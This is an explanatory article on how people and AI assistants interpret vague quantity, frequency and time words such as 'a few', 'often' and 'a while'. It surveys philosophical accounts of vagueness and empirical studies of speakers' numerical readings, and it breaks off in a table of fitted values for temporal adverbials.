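# How Language Models Interpret Vague Quantities and Durations

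## What makes a word for an amount or a time vague

Many everyday words for amounts and times, such as "a few", "several", "soon", "in a while" and "slightly", rule out some values without fixing an exact one. Linguists and philosophers call such words vague. Vagueness rarely causes trouble between people, but it matters more when someone gives instructions to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This is because these systems increasingly act through software as well as writing text, and software usually requires exact values.

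Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Check back in a while and send me a few options." The assistant has to set a timer for a specific duration or time of day and send a specific number of options. If it returns after thirty minutes with four options, it chose both numbers itself. Another assistant could return after two hours with six options without having misunderstood the request.

People fill such gaps for each other all the time. Zhang (1998), in *Fuzziness---Vagueness---Generality---Ambiguity*, imagines a couple preparing a party. Mary asks John to buy about 20 beers and a few apples; John hesitates in the shop, buys 18 beers and five apples, and Mary seems satisfied. Nothing in Mary's words made 18 and five the right answer, and 20 and four would presumably have satisfied Mary too. (Zhang's own term for this property is "fuzziness". Most philosophers say "vagueness".)

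### Borderline cases and the sorites argument

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where competent speakers cannot say whether it applies. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which anyone can check by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which can remain unclear after the count. Similarly, three options are a few and forty are not, but someone can know everything on a list of seven options and still hesitate to call them a few.

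Ordinary ignorance can look like vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a boy who may or may not be obese, judging by his appearance. His mother may remove some of the doubt by calculating his body mass index, and more by consulting a weight-for-height chart. The boy is a borderline case in the full sense only if no possible inquiry could settle the question. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, writing in 1902, traced such cases to the speaker, whose "habits of language were indeterminate". If Peirce was right, a user who asked an assistant for a few options may have had no view, not even an unspoken one, on whether seven would be too many. In that case, a clarifying question can prompt the user to decide but cannot uncover an earlier decision.

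Borderline cases lead to a paradox that the ancient Greeks knew as the sorites, from their word for a heap. The original version concerns grains of sand. Run on "a few", one item at a time, it goes like this:

1. Three options are a few options.
2. If some number of options is a few, then one more option still makes a few.
3. Therefore four options are a few, and so are five, and six, and eventually four hundred.

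The first line is true, the conclusion is absurd, and the logic is valid, so the second line must be false. But that means some number of options is a few while the next number is not. Hardly anyone believes that English has a rule setting the upper limit of "a few" between, say, six and seven.

The second line is weaker here than in the version about sand. Nobody would notice one grain more or less in a heap of ten thousand, but going from three options to four adds a third to the list, so a speaker might reasonably refuse a step at some point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness cites Diana Raffman's evidence that a minority of fluent speakers put a sharp boundary even between yellow and orange. Such a speaker still cannot show that someone who stops one step later is mistaken. The argument keeps its full force for durations. If thirty minutes is "a while", so is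 thirty minutes and one second, and enough such steps add up to a year.

Adding a middle zone, with three to five as "a few", six to eight as doubtful and nine as too many, does not help much, because the edges of that zone are vague too. Speakers are as unsure where the doubtful cases begin as they were about where "a few" ends. Likewise, twilight is borderline between day and night, and nobody can say to the minute when it starts. The same entry observes that a pupil who cannot recognise borderline cases of "noonish" has not mastered the suffix "-ish", since "noonish" does not mean "within ten minutes of noon". Software that stores "noonish" as 11:50 to 12:10 gives the word that incorrect meaning, though the fixed range may be useful.

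### Ambiguity, missing information and loose talk

Not every unclear request contains a vague word. Three other phenomena produce similar confusion and call for different remedies.

Linguists often treat vagueness together with ambiguity, its closest relative, as two kinds of uncertainty about interpretation. Kennedy does this in *Ambiguity and Vagueness* but insists that the two are distinct. "Next Friday" is ambiguous because, said on a Wednesday, it means the Friday two days away for some speakers and the Friday nine days away for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes a contradiction test for ambiguity. The test puts an expression into a sentence that seems to contradict itself and checks whether the sentence can still be true. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true if one bank is beside a river, but "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot.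 By this test "next Friday" is ambiguous and "a few" is not, since "I meant next Friday, not next Friday" makes sense with stress on the right word and "I wanted a few, not a few" does not. The test is imperfect, because with enough stress even "he's tall but he's not tall" can be consistent when two people apply different standards.

Vague and ambiguous expressions also differ in how far apart their readings lie, a reading being the value that someone takes an expression to stand for on one occasion. Égré points out that the precise versions of a vague word sit next to each other, as "taller than 185 cm" sits next to "taller than 186 cm", while the meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bat" are usually unrelated. Splitting the difference between two people's ideas of "a few" therefore gives a sensible number, but if two people have different Fridays in mind for a meeting, the midpoint is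 a day early in the week between them, which neither person meant.

Some requests leave out the amount or time altogether, as "Remind me to call Anna" does. A request is underspecified when it lacks information needed to settle what the user wants, either because its words are vague or because it leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The meaning is clear but does not include which sister. One way to tell omission from vagueness is to test whether a specific value strains the words. A reminder after ninety seconds strains "in a while", but a reminder at three in the morning, though unwelcome, is consistent with "Remind me to call Anna". The vague phrase therefore gives the assistant some information about the time, while the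 request without one leaves it to rely on the hour, the calendar and whatever it knows about Anna.

People also use exact words loosely. Someone who says "it's three o'clock" at 2:58 has said something strictly false but near enough to the truth. *Pragmatic halos* (Lasersohn, 1999) gives a formal account of this loose use and separates it from vagueness. A word's halo is the set of near misses that don't matter in the context, so the halo of "three o'clock" might run from 2:55 to 3:05. The test for telling them apart is to add "exactly". At 2:58, "it's exactly three o'clock" is no longer near enough to the truth, whereas "exactly a few" is nonsense because "a few" has no exact value.

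Carter, in *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*, gives the example of a guest, Lena, who reaches a party at 9:02. If the question is who was there before midnight, "Lena arrived at 9 o'clock" is a good answer, even though it is two minutes off. Words like "exactly" remove this slack, while words like "about" and "roughly" build it into the literal meaning, which turns an exact number into a vague expression. Zhang notes that whether 14 counts as "about 20" varies with the context and the individual. An assistant told "remind me in an hour" can safely take the words literally and set a timer for 3,600 seconds. If it is told "in about an hour", it knows the time should be near one hour but still has to choose exactly when.

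### Three accounts of the boundary

Philosophers disagree about what lies at the edge of a vague word, and the disagreement bears on how a machine should choose a number.

In *What makes it a heap?*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (1996) defends the epistemic account of vagueness, on which there is a largest number that counts as a few but speakers cannot recognise it. The usage of a whole community fixes this line, which makes its position practically unpredictable, so anyone who judged a case right beside it correctly would be correct by luck. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. For a machine, though, the account turns choosing a number into an estimation problem. The machine can give each possible position of the line a probability, then pick a number that very probably falls inside. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics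 of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, built a model on this basis for "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". However, they fitted it to native speakers' ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well each phrase applied. Someone who thinks these phrases apply by degrees could have used the same ratings, so the model's fit is no evidence that a sharp line exists.

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Kit Fine (1975) treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. Fine invents a predicate, "nice", with two rules: a number above 15 is nice and a number below 13 is not. Neither rule covers the numbers between. People can close such a gap in several admissible ways. On Fine's view, called supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If "a few" may end anywhere from five to eight, "four options are a few" is true, "twelve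 are a few" is false, and "seven are a few" is neither. The second line of the sorites is false wherever the boundary is drawn, but the number at which it fails varies. Critics call this evasive because the supervaluationist asserts that there is a last number that counts as a few and then denies meaning it. A machine that follows Fine should prefer numbers that count as a few on every possible boundary, here three, four or five. If it must choose between seven and eight, the account gives no reason to favour seven unless the designer also counts how many of the possible boundaries include each number.

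The word may instead fit to a degree. Lotfi Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) defined a class with "a continuum of grades of membership", in which each object has a grade between 0 and 1. Four options might be a few to degree 1, six to degree 0.6 and ten to degree 0.1. Each step of the sorites is then slightly less than fully true, and the shortfalls add up. This approach suits a machine well, because the machine can weigh the grade against other things and send a sixth option if it is excellent. But a grade of 0.6 seems too exact for a vague word, and the philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected that the approach replaces one artificial line with infinitely many. The usual rule for conjunctions also causes a logical problem. It gives a conjunction the lower grade of its two parts, so "six is a few and six is not a few" is true to degree 0.4, when it should simply be false.

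All three accounts allow "a few options" to mean four, but they differ over six or seven. Égré thinks the best description of vague words combines ignorance with open meaning. This seems right for practical purposes, because a designer rarely needs to know which of the two makes a user hesitate. Even if "a few" definitely meant three to six, the assistant would still have to choose among four numbers.

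### Four ways to write down what "a few" means

Anyone comparing a language model's choices with people's has to specify what the vague word means, and there are four common ways to do it.

The crudest way to represent a vague word is as a single number, such as "a few" = 4. A single number is often all that fits into a tool call, a structured instruction from a model to software, but it leaves out whether five would also do. An assistant that reports back with "the four options you asked for" also commits false precision, which means treating a vague word as if the speaker had fixed a more exact value than they did. A range, such as three to six, keeps more of the meaning, but it has the sharp boundaries that the sorites paradox makes implausible, and it treats three and six as equally good fits.

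A membership function gives, for each number, the degree from 0 to 1 to which a word fits it. A distribution of readings gives the share of people who take the word to mean each number. The two are easy to confuse because both peak in the same region. The figures below are invented for illustration and apply only to lists of options, since what counts as "a few" also depends on what is counted.

| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
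|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree to which "a few" fits | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of people who mean this number | 5% | 45% | 25% | 15% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

The shares add up to 100%, but the degrees have no fixed total. In this example, five fits "a few" quite well, although only 15% of people have five in mind. The degrees measure how readily people would call a number "a few", while the shares measure how many items people wanted. The shares are closer to what an assistant needs when it decides how long to make the list.

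A smooth curve does not imply that Zadeh's account is right, since Égré derives one for "tall" from sharp thresholds that vary around an average of 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a man's height exceeds the threshold is then about 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. Probabilities also explain how a word without a boundary can be informative. A listener who learns that someone is taller than 173 cm rules out every height below that, while one who learns that someone is tall rules out nothing but shifts some probability towards greater heights. Vague words also let speakers stay truthful about things they do not know exactly. For example, a user who has not yet seen the options can hardly know how many are worth reading.

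Language models add variation of their own because they produce text by sampling. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the system draws one, usually with some randomness. The same request for "a few options" can therefore produce four options one time and five the next. Researchers can repeat the request a hundred times and compare the model's distribution of readings with the human one.

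## How many "a few" is and how often "often" is

In *Why is A Few Sometimes A Lot?* (2012), Pogue, Jalabi and Le Corre asked 19 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada to put numbers on "a few" and "a lot" for 20 everyday things, and to estimate the average for each. The students' answers averaged about 76 for someone with "a few friends on Facebook" and about four for someone who owns "a lot of houses".

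The researchers expected half of the things, such as houses and guitars, to come in small numbers and the other half, such as emails and Facebook friends, to come in larger ones. The mean answers for each half were:

| Things that come in | Estimated average | "A few" | "A lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| small numbers | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| large numbers | 73.6 | 20.6 | 264.3 |

The estimated average rises about fiftyfold from the first row to the second, while the reading of "a few" rises about ninefold, so readings of "a few" follow the usual amount only loosely. They are above the usual amount for things that come in small numbers, so someone with a few guitars has more than most people. "A few" therefore cannot simply mean "fewer than usual", which is closer to the meaning of "few" without the article.

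### Whether "a few" has a fixed range

Pogue's master's thesis, *What makes a few more than a lot* (2013), compared two explanations for these answers. On the first, "a few" always means roughly three to five, but people use it loosely, as they say "three o'clock" at 2:58. A listener who hears that Tara has a few friends on Facebook knows that hardly anyone there has only five and assumes a small but believable number, such as 76. On the second, "a few" has no range until the context supplies one, just as "tall" means a different height for a mug than for a building. The range depends on the comparison class, which is the set of cases against which an amount counts as large or small. For Tara, that might be other people's numbers of Facebook friends.

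If listeners are merely forgiving, their readings should rise above five only where three to five would be implausible. Pogue tested this by having 44 students rate the plausibility of sentences such as "Megan is tagged in four photos online" from 1 to 5. Most of the small numbers were believable. Three to five emails in a week scored 4.4 and three to five tagged photos scored 3.8, yet students read "a few emails" as about eight and "a few photos" as 27. Only the rating for Facebook friends was clearly below the middle of the scale, at 2.5. This counts against the idea that listeners are merely forgiving, although, as Pogue also notes, the test assumes that the fixed range would be three to five. A range of three to ten would fit the reading for emails but not the one for photos.

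In a second experiment, 78 people recruited online saw a sentence with a number, such as "Jason has 10 friends on Facebook", and then the same sentence with "a few" in its place. They rated the second as a description of the first, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). Nobody had to guess a number, so nobody had to be generous to the speaker. Some of the mean ratings for "a few" were:

| | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
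|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Shirts | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Friends on Facebook | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Pogue takes the differences between the rows as support for the context-dependent explanation. The table also gives the fixed explanation some support, because three and five were acceptable in every row and only the upper limit varied. Ten is still a few for Facebook friends, doubtful for shirts and too many for smartphones. "A few" seems to have a stable core of about three to five and an upper limit that depends on the comparison class. The lower limit of "a lot" also depends on the comparison class, since five smartphones are a lot (3.7) and five Facebook friends are not (1.3).

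The meanings of "a couple" and "dozens" hardly changed with what was being counted. Participants accepted two as "a couple" for everything and were mostly undecided about three. They rejected 20 as "dozens" and accepted 40, whether the things were guitars or pennies. A designer could safely give these two terms fixed ranges, but not "a few" or "a lot".

Students in the survey read "a few friends on Facebook" as 76, while people in the rating experiment were already lukewarm about using the phrase for 20. The samples differed, but so did the tasks. The students had to guess a number from the phrase, so they drew on what they knew about how many friends people have, which raised their guesses. The raters were given a number and judged only whether the phrase fit it. The survey therefore measured a distribution of readings, while the ratings come closer to a membership function.

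Like the students in the survey, an assistant that receives "a few" has to interpret the phrase, but its user is usually making a request, not reporting a fact. Tara already has a certain number of friends when someone describes them, but the number of options to list depends on how many the user wants to read, which can be far fewer than the number available.

Pogue's third experiment removed background knowledge. Thirty-two students learned about invented objects, such as "glicks", that people in southern Mexico supposedly collect. They saw three collectors who each owned the same number, either small (3 or 5) or large (30 or 40), and then heard that a fourth collector had "a few". The students could choose a card with 5 or 10 objects, a card with twice as many, or a blank card for any other number. The three examples changed how many objects students took "a few" to mean. When the first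 three collectors owned many objects, 66% chose the card with the smaller visible number. When they owned only 3 or 5, 22% did, and most chose the blank card.

Even so, some students did not follow the examples. In the version with 5 and 40 objects, which Pogue and colleagues had reported a year earlier, 4 of 16 students turned down the visible cards after seeing three people with 40 objects each. Those four put "a few" at 3.3 on average. Pogue concedes that the design also has a weakness. Because all three collectors owned exactly the same number, students may have concluded that nobody owns three to five glicks, in which case a forgiving listener would also choose a larger number.

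### Counting and proportion

"Few" and "many" can each refer to a count or to a share. *Semantic values as latent parameters* (Schöller and Franke, 2015) takes this distinction from the linguist Barbara Partee. In the counting sense, "Melanie owns few pairs of shoes" means that the number of pairs is at most some maximum. In the proportional sense, "Chris ate many of the 12 muffins" means that Chris ate at least some minimum share of them. Partee's definitions don't specify either cut-off.

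The two senses of "many" can give opposite answers. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clean up a folder of 50,000 files and says, "Stop if many of them are duplicates." The assistant scans every file and finds 400 duplicates, which is a large count but only 0.8% of the files. The words "of them" favour the proportional sense, under which the assistant should carry on.

The proportional sense of "many" has no fixed cut-off, such as half, because the share people take it to mean depends on what they expect. *How many manys?* (Schöller and Franke) tested this with 160 people recruited online. In one story, there were 12 muffins on the table and Ed ate many of them. Some participants read that Ed arrived hungry and others that he arrived full, and they then guessed how many he ate. Over 16 stories, the average reading of plain "many" was 73% of the total when the story led people to expect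 a high number and 58% when it led them to expect a low one. For 12 muffins, that is about nine against about seven. With "many of the", the gap narrowed to 67% against 58%. Whether the total was 9 or 12 made no detectable difference.

### The same position on different expectations

If both counts and shares move with expectations, the stable part of the meaning may be a position among the expected amounts. The psychologist Herbert Clark suggested in 1991 that "few" picks out roughly the 25th percentile of the amounts that a listener thinks possible in the situation. Tim Fernando and Hans Kamp turned this into a formal rule in 1996. As Schöller and Franke state it, a person has expectations P, which give each possible amount a probability before anyone says "few" or "many". Each word then has a threshold θ (theta), which is the same in every context:

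- "Many" is true of every amount from x_min upwards, where x_min is the smallest n for which P(amount ≤ n) > θ_many.
- "Few" is true of every amount up to x_max, where x_max is the largest n for which P(amount ≤ n) < θ_few.

The rule is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a user says, "Wake me if many messages come in overnight", and assume thresholds of 0.75 for "many" and 0.25 for "few". This user has a quiet inbox, and past nights give the following (invented) chances:

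| Messages overnight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at most this many | 10% | 30% | 55% | 73% | 87% | 95% |

The assistant reads along the bottom row until the figure first exceeds 75%, which happens at four messages, so "many" starts at four. For another user, who runs a help desk, the chance of at most 46 messages is 74% and the chance of at most 47 is 76%, so "many" starts at 47. The word means the same thing in both cases, but the expected number of messages differs.

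The same happens with measured expectations. *Bayesian Modeling of Quantifier Cardinal Reference Variability*, by Reese, Jasbi and Morgan, illustrates the rule with expectations collected from participants and a threshold of 0.4. "Many" cups of coffee in a week then starts at 8, and "many" students in a class at 17.

The rule for "few" works poorly when the usual amounts are tiny. In the inbox example, "few" might cover anything up to 28 messages for the help desk. For the quiet inbox, the largest number with a chance below 25% is zero, so only a night without messages would count as having few. Most speakers would say "no messages" for that, and "few" for one or two.

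Schöller and Franke tested the rule on 15 everyday contexts, including burgers eaten in a month, points scored by a basketball team and minutes spent commuting. Eighty people rated how likely each range of amounts was, which gave the expectations P. Another 350 judged whether a sentence with "few" or "many" described a given range well, and 60 chose the range they thought a speaker had in mind. Schöller and Franke then inferred the thresholds that best explained the answers in each context.

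No single threshold was credible for all 15 contexts. For "many", 11 contexts were compatible with a value between 0.74 and 0.76. For "few", 13 contexts shared only a narrow band of values below 0.01, far below Clark's 25th percentile, although ten of them overlapped over a wider interval. Schöller and Franke leave open whether the rule is plausible.

Some contexts did not fit the rule. One sentence said that Roger had lived with his parents for "few" or "many" years before moving out. Readers could compare Roger with children who left home early or with men who left as adults, and the rule does not specify which group to use. Another sentence concerned a woman who smokes "few" or "many" cigarettes a day. Most participants accepted "few" only for the lowest range and "many" for every range above it. Schöller and Franke suspect that people were also considering how many cigarettes someone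 ought to smoke. If so, the expectations in the rule would have to include norms as well as statistics, and norms are harder to measure.

*How many manys?* extends the test to proportional "many". With one threshold for all contexts, the best estimate is 0.69 for the counting sense and 0.83 for the proportional one. A separate threshold for each context fitted the data better, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. On the study's score, where lower is better, the separate thresholds got 889 against 978 for the proportional sentences and 995 against 1,076 for the counting ones. Statisticians usually judge this score by the absolute gap and treat more than about ten points as strong evidence against the worse model, so gaps of more than 80 points are strong evidence against a single threshold. Schöller and Franke call the differences small because they are at most 10% of the total.

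Their better argument for a common threshold is that a child who needed separate thresholds for muffins, shoes and tennis matches could never use "many" in a new situation, which people do constantly. Reese and colleagues tested "few", "several" and "many" in 16 contexts. Separate thresholds again fitted best, but common ones were not significantly worse. The lower edges of "many" and "several" were fairly stable across contexts, while the upper edge of "several" varied most. The rule is probably most useful to an assistant as a default, with the assistant estimating what is usual in the situation and starting "many" around the top quarter.

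### How the other available words shape a reading

The threshold rule applies to one word at a time, but speakers choose between words. A speaker could describe three red circles out of ten as "some", "a few" or "less than half". Van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland studied this choice in *Probabilistic pragmatics explains gradience and focality in natural language quantification* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). Each of 600 people described ten displays of 432 circles, some red and the rest black, by completing the sentence "___ of the circles are red" in their own words. The instructions discouraged exact numbers.

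Seventeen expressions, from "none" and "hardly any" to "almost all" and "all", made up 87% of the answers. The curve for each expression, plotted against the number of red circles, rose to a peak and then fell, and neighbouring curves overlapped. *Speaking of quantifiers*, by Van Tiel, Franke and colleagues, reports a companion task in which 50 people added red circles to a grid to show the lowest, highest and most likely number for each of 16 expressions. These readings also clustered.

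Van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland show that sharp cut-offs can produce the curves if speakers also think about their listeners. In classical logic, "some of the circles are red" is true of any number from 1 to 432, yet hardly anyone says "some" when 400 are red. Another explanation for the curves is that each word has a prototype instead of a sharp cut-off. The prototype is the amount the word fits best, and the fit declines on either side. The prototype of "most" might lie at 75%.

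Their model of a speaker works as follows. The speaker imagines a listener who knows only the literal cut-offs and who, on hearing a word, guesses evenly among all the numbers of which it is true. The speaker then favours the word that gives this listener the best chance of guessing correctly. Suppose there are only three expressions: "some", true from 1 to 432; "most", true from 217 up; and "almost all", true from 400 up (the last cut-off is invented). They cover 432, 216 and 33 numbers, so a listener's chance of hitting the right one is 1 in 432, 1 in 216 or 1 in 33. If speakers choose each true expression in proportion to that chance, they will describe the displays like this:

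| Red circles | "some" | "most" | "almost all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 410 | 6% | 12% | 81% |

"Some" remains true throughout and its meaning doesn't change, but its curve falls because speakers use it less as better words become available.

The full model also accounts for some words coming to mind more easily than others, as "most" does compared with "the majority". It also allows for the fact that people can't tell at a glance whether 210 or 220 circles are red, which makes every cut-off less sharp. The researchers measured this imprecision separately by having 20 people estimate the proportion of red circles.

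They then fitted four models to the data, with either sharp cut-offs or prototypes, and with speakers who either considered the listener or only avoided saying false things. To compare them, they used each model to predict the answers of 200 new people. In these scores, the number closest to zero is best:

| | Speaker ignores the listener | Speaker considers the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-offs | −1,717 | −1,625 |
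| Prototypes | −1,660 | −1,675 |

The model with sharp cut-offs did worst without reasoning about the listener and best with it. In a further test, 200 people rated the words each model chose, and only the cut-off model with listener reasoning produced words that they did not rate significantly below human ones. This is weak support for that model, because all four models came within about two points of the human average of 75 out of 100. Like Égré's curve for "tall", the comparison shows only that smooth curves are compatible with sharp cut-offs, which is what van Tiel and colleagues set out to establish. *Bespoke Probabilistic Modelling Reveals Subtle Effects of Autism on Pragmatic Optimisation* (van Tiel, Franke and colleagues, 2026) has since used this kind of modelling to compare groups of speakers.

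Imprecise perception of quantity matters less for short lists, since anyone can count five options, but the other words a speaker could have used still affect the meaning. Pogue and colleagues suggest that "a few" may start at three because a speaker who meant two would have said "a couple" or "a pair", and may stop at about five because a speaker who meant more would have said "several" or "a handful". By the same reasoning, an assistant can treat two as a poor reading of "a few", even though few people would call it wrong. A user who wanted exactly two options could easily have said "two".

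### Numbers for "sometimes" and "often"

Words for frequency, from "never" to "always", raise the same problem. Bocklisch, Bocklisch and Krems (2011), in *Sometimes, often, and always*, measured 11 of them in German. For each word, 85 students at Chemnitz University of Technology gave a typical, a lowest and a highest value. To avoid percentages, the questionnaire asked in how many of 100 work tasks something happens if it happens "sometimes", "often" and so on. The first two columns below give the mean and standard deviation of the typical values. The last gives the average lowest and highest values, calculated from the published curves.

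| Expression (German original) | Typical value, out of 100 | Standard deviation | Average lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (nie) | 1 | 2 | 0–4 |
| Almost never (fast nie) | 8 | 5 | 4–13 |
| Infrequently (selten) | 19 | 6 | 13–25 |
| Occasionally (gelegentlich) | 29 | 12 | 21–36 |
| Sometimes (manchmal) | 33 | 11 | 26–40 |
| In half of the cases (in der Hälfte der Fälle) | 50 | 1 | 45–55 |
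| Frequently (häufig) | 66 | 15 | 55–75 |
| Often (oft) | 70 | 13 | 61–78 |
| Most of the time (meistens) | 75 | 9 | 68–83 |
| Almost always (fast immer) | 88 | 9 | 82–94 |
| Always (immer) | 97 | 6 | 93–100 |

The students largely agreed about the ends of the scale and about "in half of the cases", but much less about the words in between. For "often", each student allowed, on average, eight or nine cases either side of a typical value. The typical values varied more than that between students, with a standard deviation of 13.

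Bocklisch and colleagues used the three numbers to build a membership function for each expression. The function peaks at the mean typical value. The average lowest and highest values set its width, and the spread of the answers determines how steeply it falls. The two sides can differ in shape, and the curve never quite reaches zero, since another sample of people might give a value outside the observed range.

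The curves show which words differ in meaning. The researchers measure the share of two curves that does not overlap, from 0 for identical curves to 1 for separate ones, and treat two words as clearly different at 0.7 or above. "Frequently" and "often" score 0.19 and "occasionally" and "sometimes" score 0.25, so the words in each pair mean practically the same thing. "Sometimes" and "often" score 0.82, which makes them clearly different.

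The researchers also tested the conversion from number back to word, assigning each student's typical value to the expression whose curve was highest at that point. This method matched 99% of the values for "in half of the cases" to the original expression. For "often", it matched only 42% correctly and assigned nearly as many to "most of the time". For "occasionally", it matched one value in 85. A system that converts "often" into 70 and later converts 70 back into a word may well return a different word from the one the user chose.

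The spacing is also uneven. The step from "sometimes" to "in half of the cases" is 17, while the step from "frequently" to "often" is less than 4. This matters for questionnaires, where researchers often code the answers from 1 to 5 and average them, as if the steps were equal. Bocklisch and colleagues examined the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire, a survey of working conditions whose scale is "almost never", "infrequently", "sometimes", "often" and "always". By the students' numbers, the steps are 10, 15, 37 and 28. The researchers prefer "never", "sometimes", "in half of the cases", "often" and "always", which they describe as nearly equidistant. The steps on that scale are 32, 17, 20 and 28, which are more even but still clearly unequal.

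These figures may not hold for other people, topics or languages, since they come from students, almost all of them women, thinking about their workload in German. Asking people directly for a word's number also makes them reflect on meanings and may lead them to draw artificial distinctions between the words they are shown, according to *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, which deals with probability words such as "likely".

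A second study by Bocklisch and colleagues contains evidence of this kind of influence. They gave one group of 51 students the five words of the original scale and another group of 42 the five words of the replacement. "Sometimes" averaged 41 in the first group and 29 in the second. The gap is nearly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The competition between words that explains the red circles would also explain this gap. The original scale has no word for the middle and has "infrequently" at around 20, so "sometimes" moves up. The replacement scale has "in half of the cases" in the middle, so "sometimes" moves down. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that the number of words offered, 5 or 11, has little systematic effect. That may be right, but which words are offered clearly matters. "Often" stayed between 69 and 73 throughout.

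A figure such as 70 out of 100 also requires a total number of occasions. "I often have to rush my work" has a natural total, the number of tasks, and 70% of them is a sensible reading. "Remind me often to drink water" has no such total, so "often" means a rate, such as once an hour, and the table doesn't help in choosing one. Frequency words therefore also have counting and proportional senses, and a system that looks up "often" in a list of percentages will handle only the proportional sense.

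Even when the total is clear, people adjust a frequency word to the comparison class they think the other person has in mind. Wänke (2002), in *Conversational norms and the interpretation of vague quantifiers*, varied what survey respondents learned about the survey's target population and topic. The groups did not differ in how often they did the thing in question, but they gave different answers on a scale of words like "rarely" and "often". Wänke concludes that respondents tried to work out which standard the researcher intended, and anchored their answers to how frequent they thought the behaviour was in the target population, or other behaviours related to the topic were.

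Someone who goes to the cinema once a month might reasonably answer "often" in a survey of the general public and "rarely" in a survey of film students. A system that reads the two answers without the surveys' introductions would conclude that they came from people with different habits. The same can happen when an assistant stores "the user often travels" without the conversation it came from. In a conversation about the travel habits of airline crew, "often" could mean most days of the month, while in one about family holidays, three trips a year might be enough.

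## How long "a while" is and when "soon" is

Words for time also depend on a comparison class. "Recently" and "just" describe how long ago something happened, "soon" and "in a bit" describe how long until something happens, and "for ages" describes how long something lasts. "A while" can be used in all three ways, as in "a while ago", "in a while", and "for a while".

Software stores a delay as the moment when a timer goes off, and a length of time as the gap between a start and an end. In English, a small word such as "ago", "in" or "for" usually shows which one the speaker means, but "in" can mean either. *Extraction and Normalization of Vague Time Expressions in German* (May, Zaczynska and colleagues, 2021) gives a pair of German sentences that work the same way in English. In "Anna will call us in ten days", the ten days come before the call, and in "he wrote the book in ten days", they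 are how long the writing took. An assistant told to "sort these files in a few minutes" could reasonably either wait a few minutes before starting or try to finish within that time.

### How the event sets the scale

People say "I just brushed my teeth" minutes afterwards and "I just had my birthday" days afterwards. Kenneweg and colleagues trace the difference to the event's usual duration and frequency, two factors that Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder identified in *Implicit quantification of temporal adverbials* (1985). A wedding takes about as long as a day at work but happens far less often in most people's lives, so "I just got married" still sounds right after a month, while "I just finished work" barely sounds right the next morning.

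Delays seem to follow the same pattern. A bus that is coming soon is probably minutes away, but an election that is coming soon may be months away. The length of "a while" probably depends more on how long something usually lasts than on how often it happens. Someone who has been in the shower for a while may have been there for 20 minutes, and someone who has lived in Leeds for a while has probably been there for years.

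The best measurements of vague time expressions concern the past. In a 2024 survey, Kenneweg and colleagues paired "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" with six events (brushing teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a sabbatical, a year abroad and a marriage) and tested each pair at seven elapsed times. Participants read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago and rated how well "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. Each event had 100 native English speakers as participants, giving 16,800 ratings, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Like Pogue's ratings of "a few", these are closer to a membership function than to a distribution of readings. *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) reuses the method in a test for language models.

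### A model with a separate time scale for each event

The factorized model that Kenneweg and colleagues published in 2025 gives each expression one meaning for all events and gives each event its own time scale. This is simpler than fitting a separate curve to each of the 24 pairs formed by six events and four expressions. The model scores a pair in two steps.

The first step converts the elapsed time t, in minutes, into a position x between 0.5 and 1:

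x = ½ × [1 + erf(t / (σ_e × √2))]

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve, and σ_e (sigma) is a number of minutes specific to the event. The idea is that the timing of any event is a little uncertain, so the position x is the probability that the event is already in the past. The position is 0.5 for an event happening now, 0.84 after σ_e minutes, and 0.98 after twice as long, and it never exceeds 1.

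The second step compares this position with the one that is typical for the expression, μ_a (mu):

score = exp(−½ × ((x − μ_a) / σ_a)²)

This is a bell curve with a height of 1 at μ_a, and σ_a sets how quickly it falls on either side. The score estimates how well the expression applies. Kenneweg and colleagues fitted all the values together, so that the scores came as close as possible to the ratings. For the four expressions they obtained:

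| Expression | Typical position (μ_a) | Width (σ_a) |
|---|---|---|
| Just | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Recently | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Some time ago | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Long time ago | 1.00 | 0.23 |

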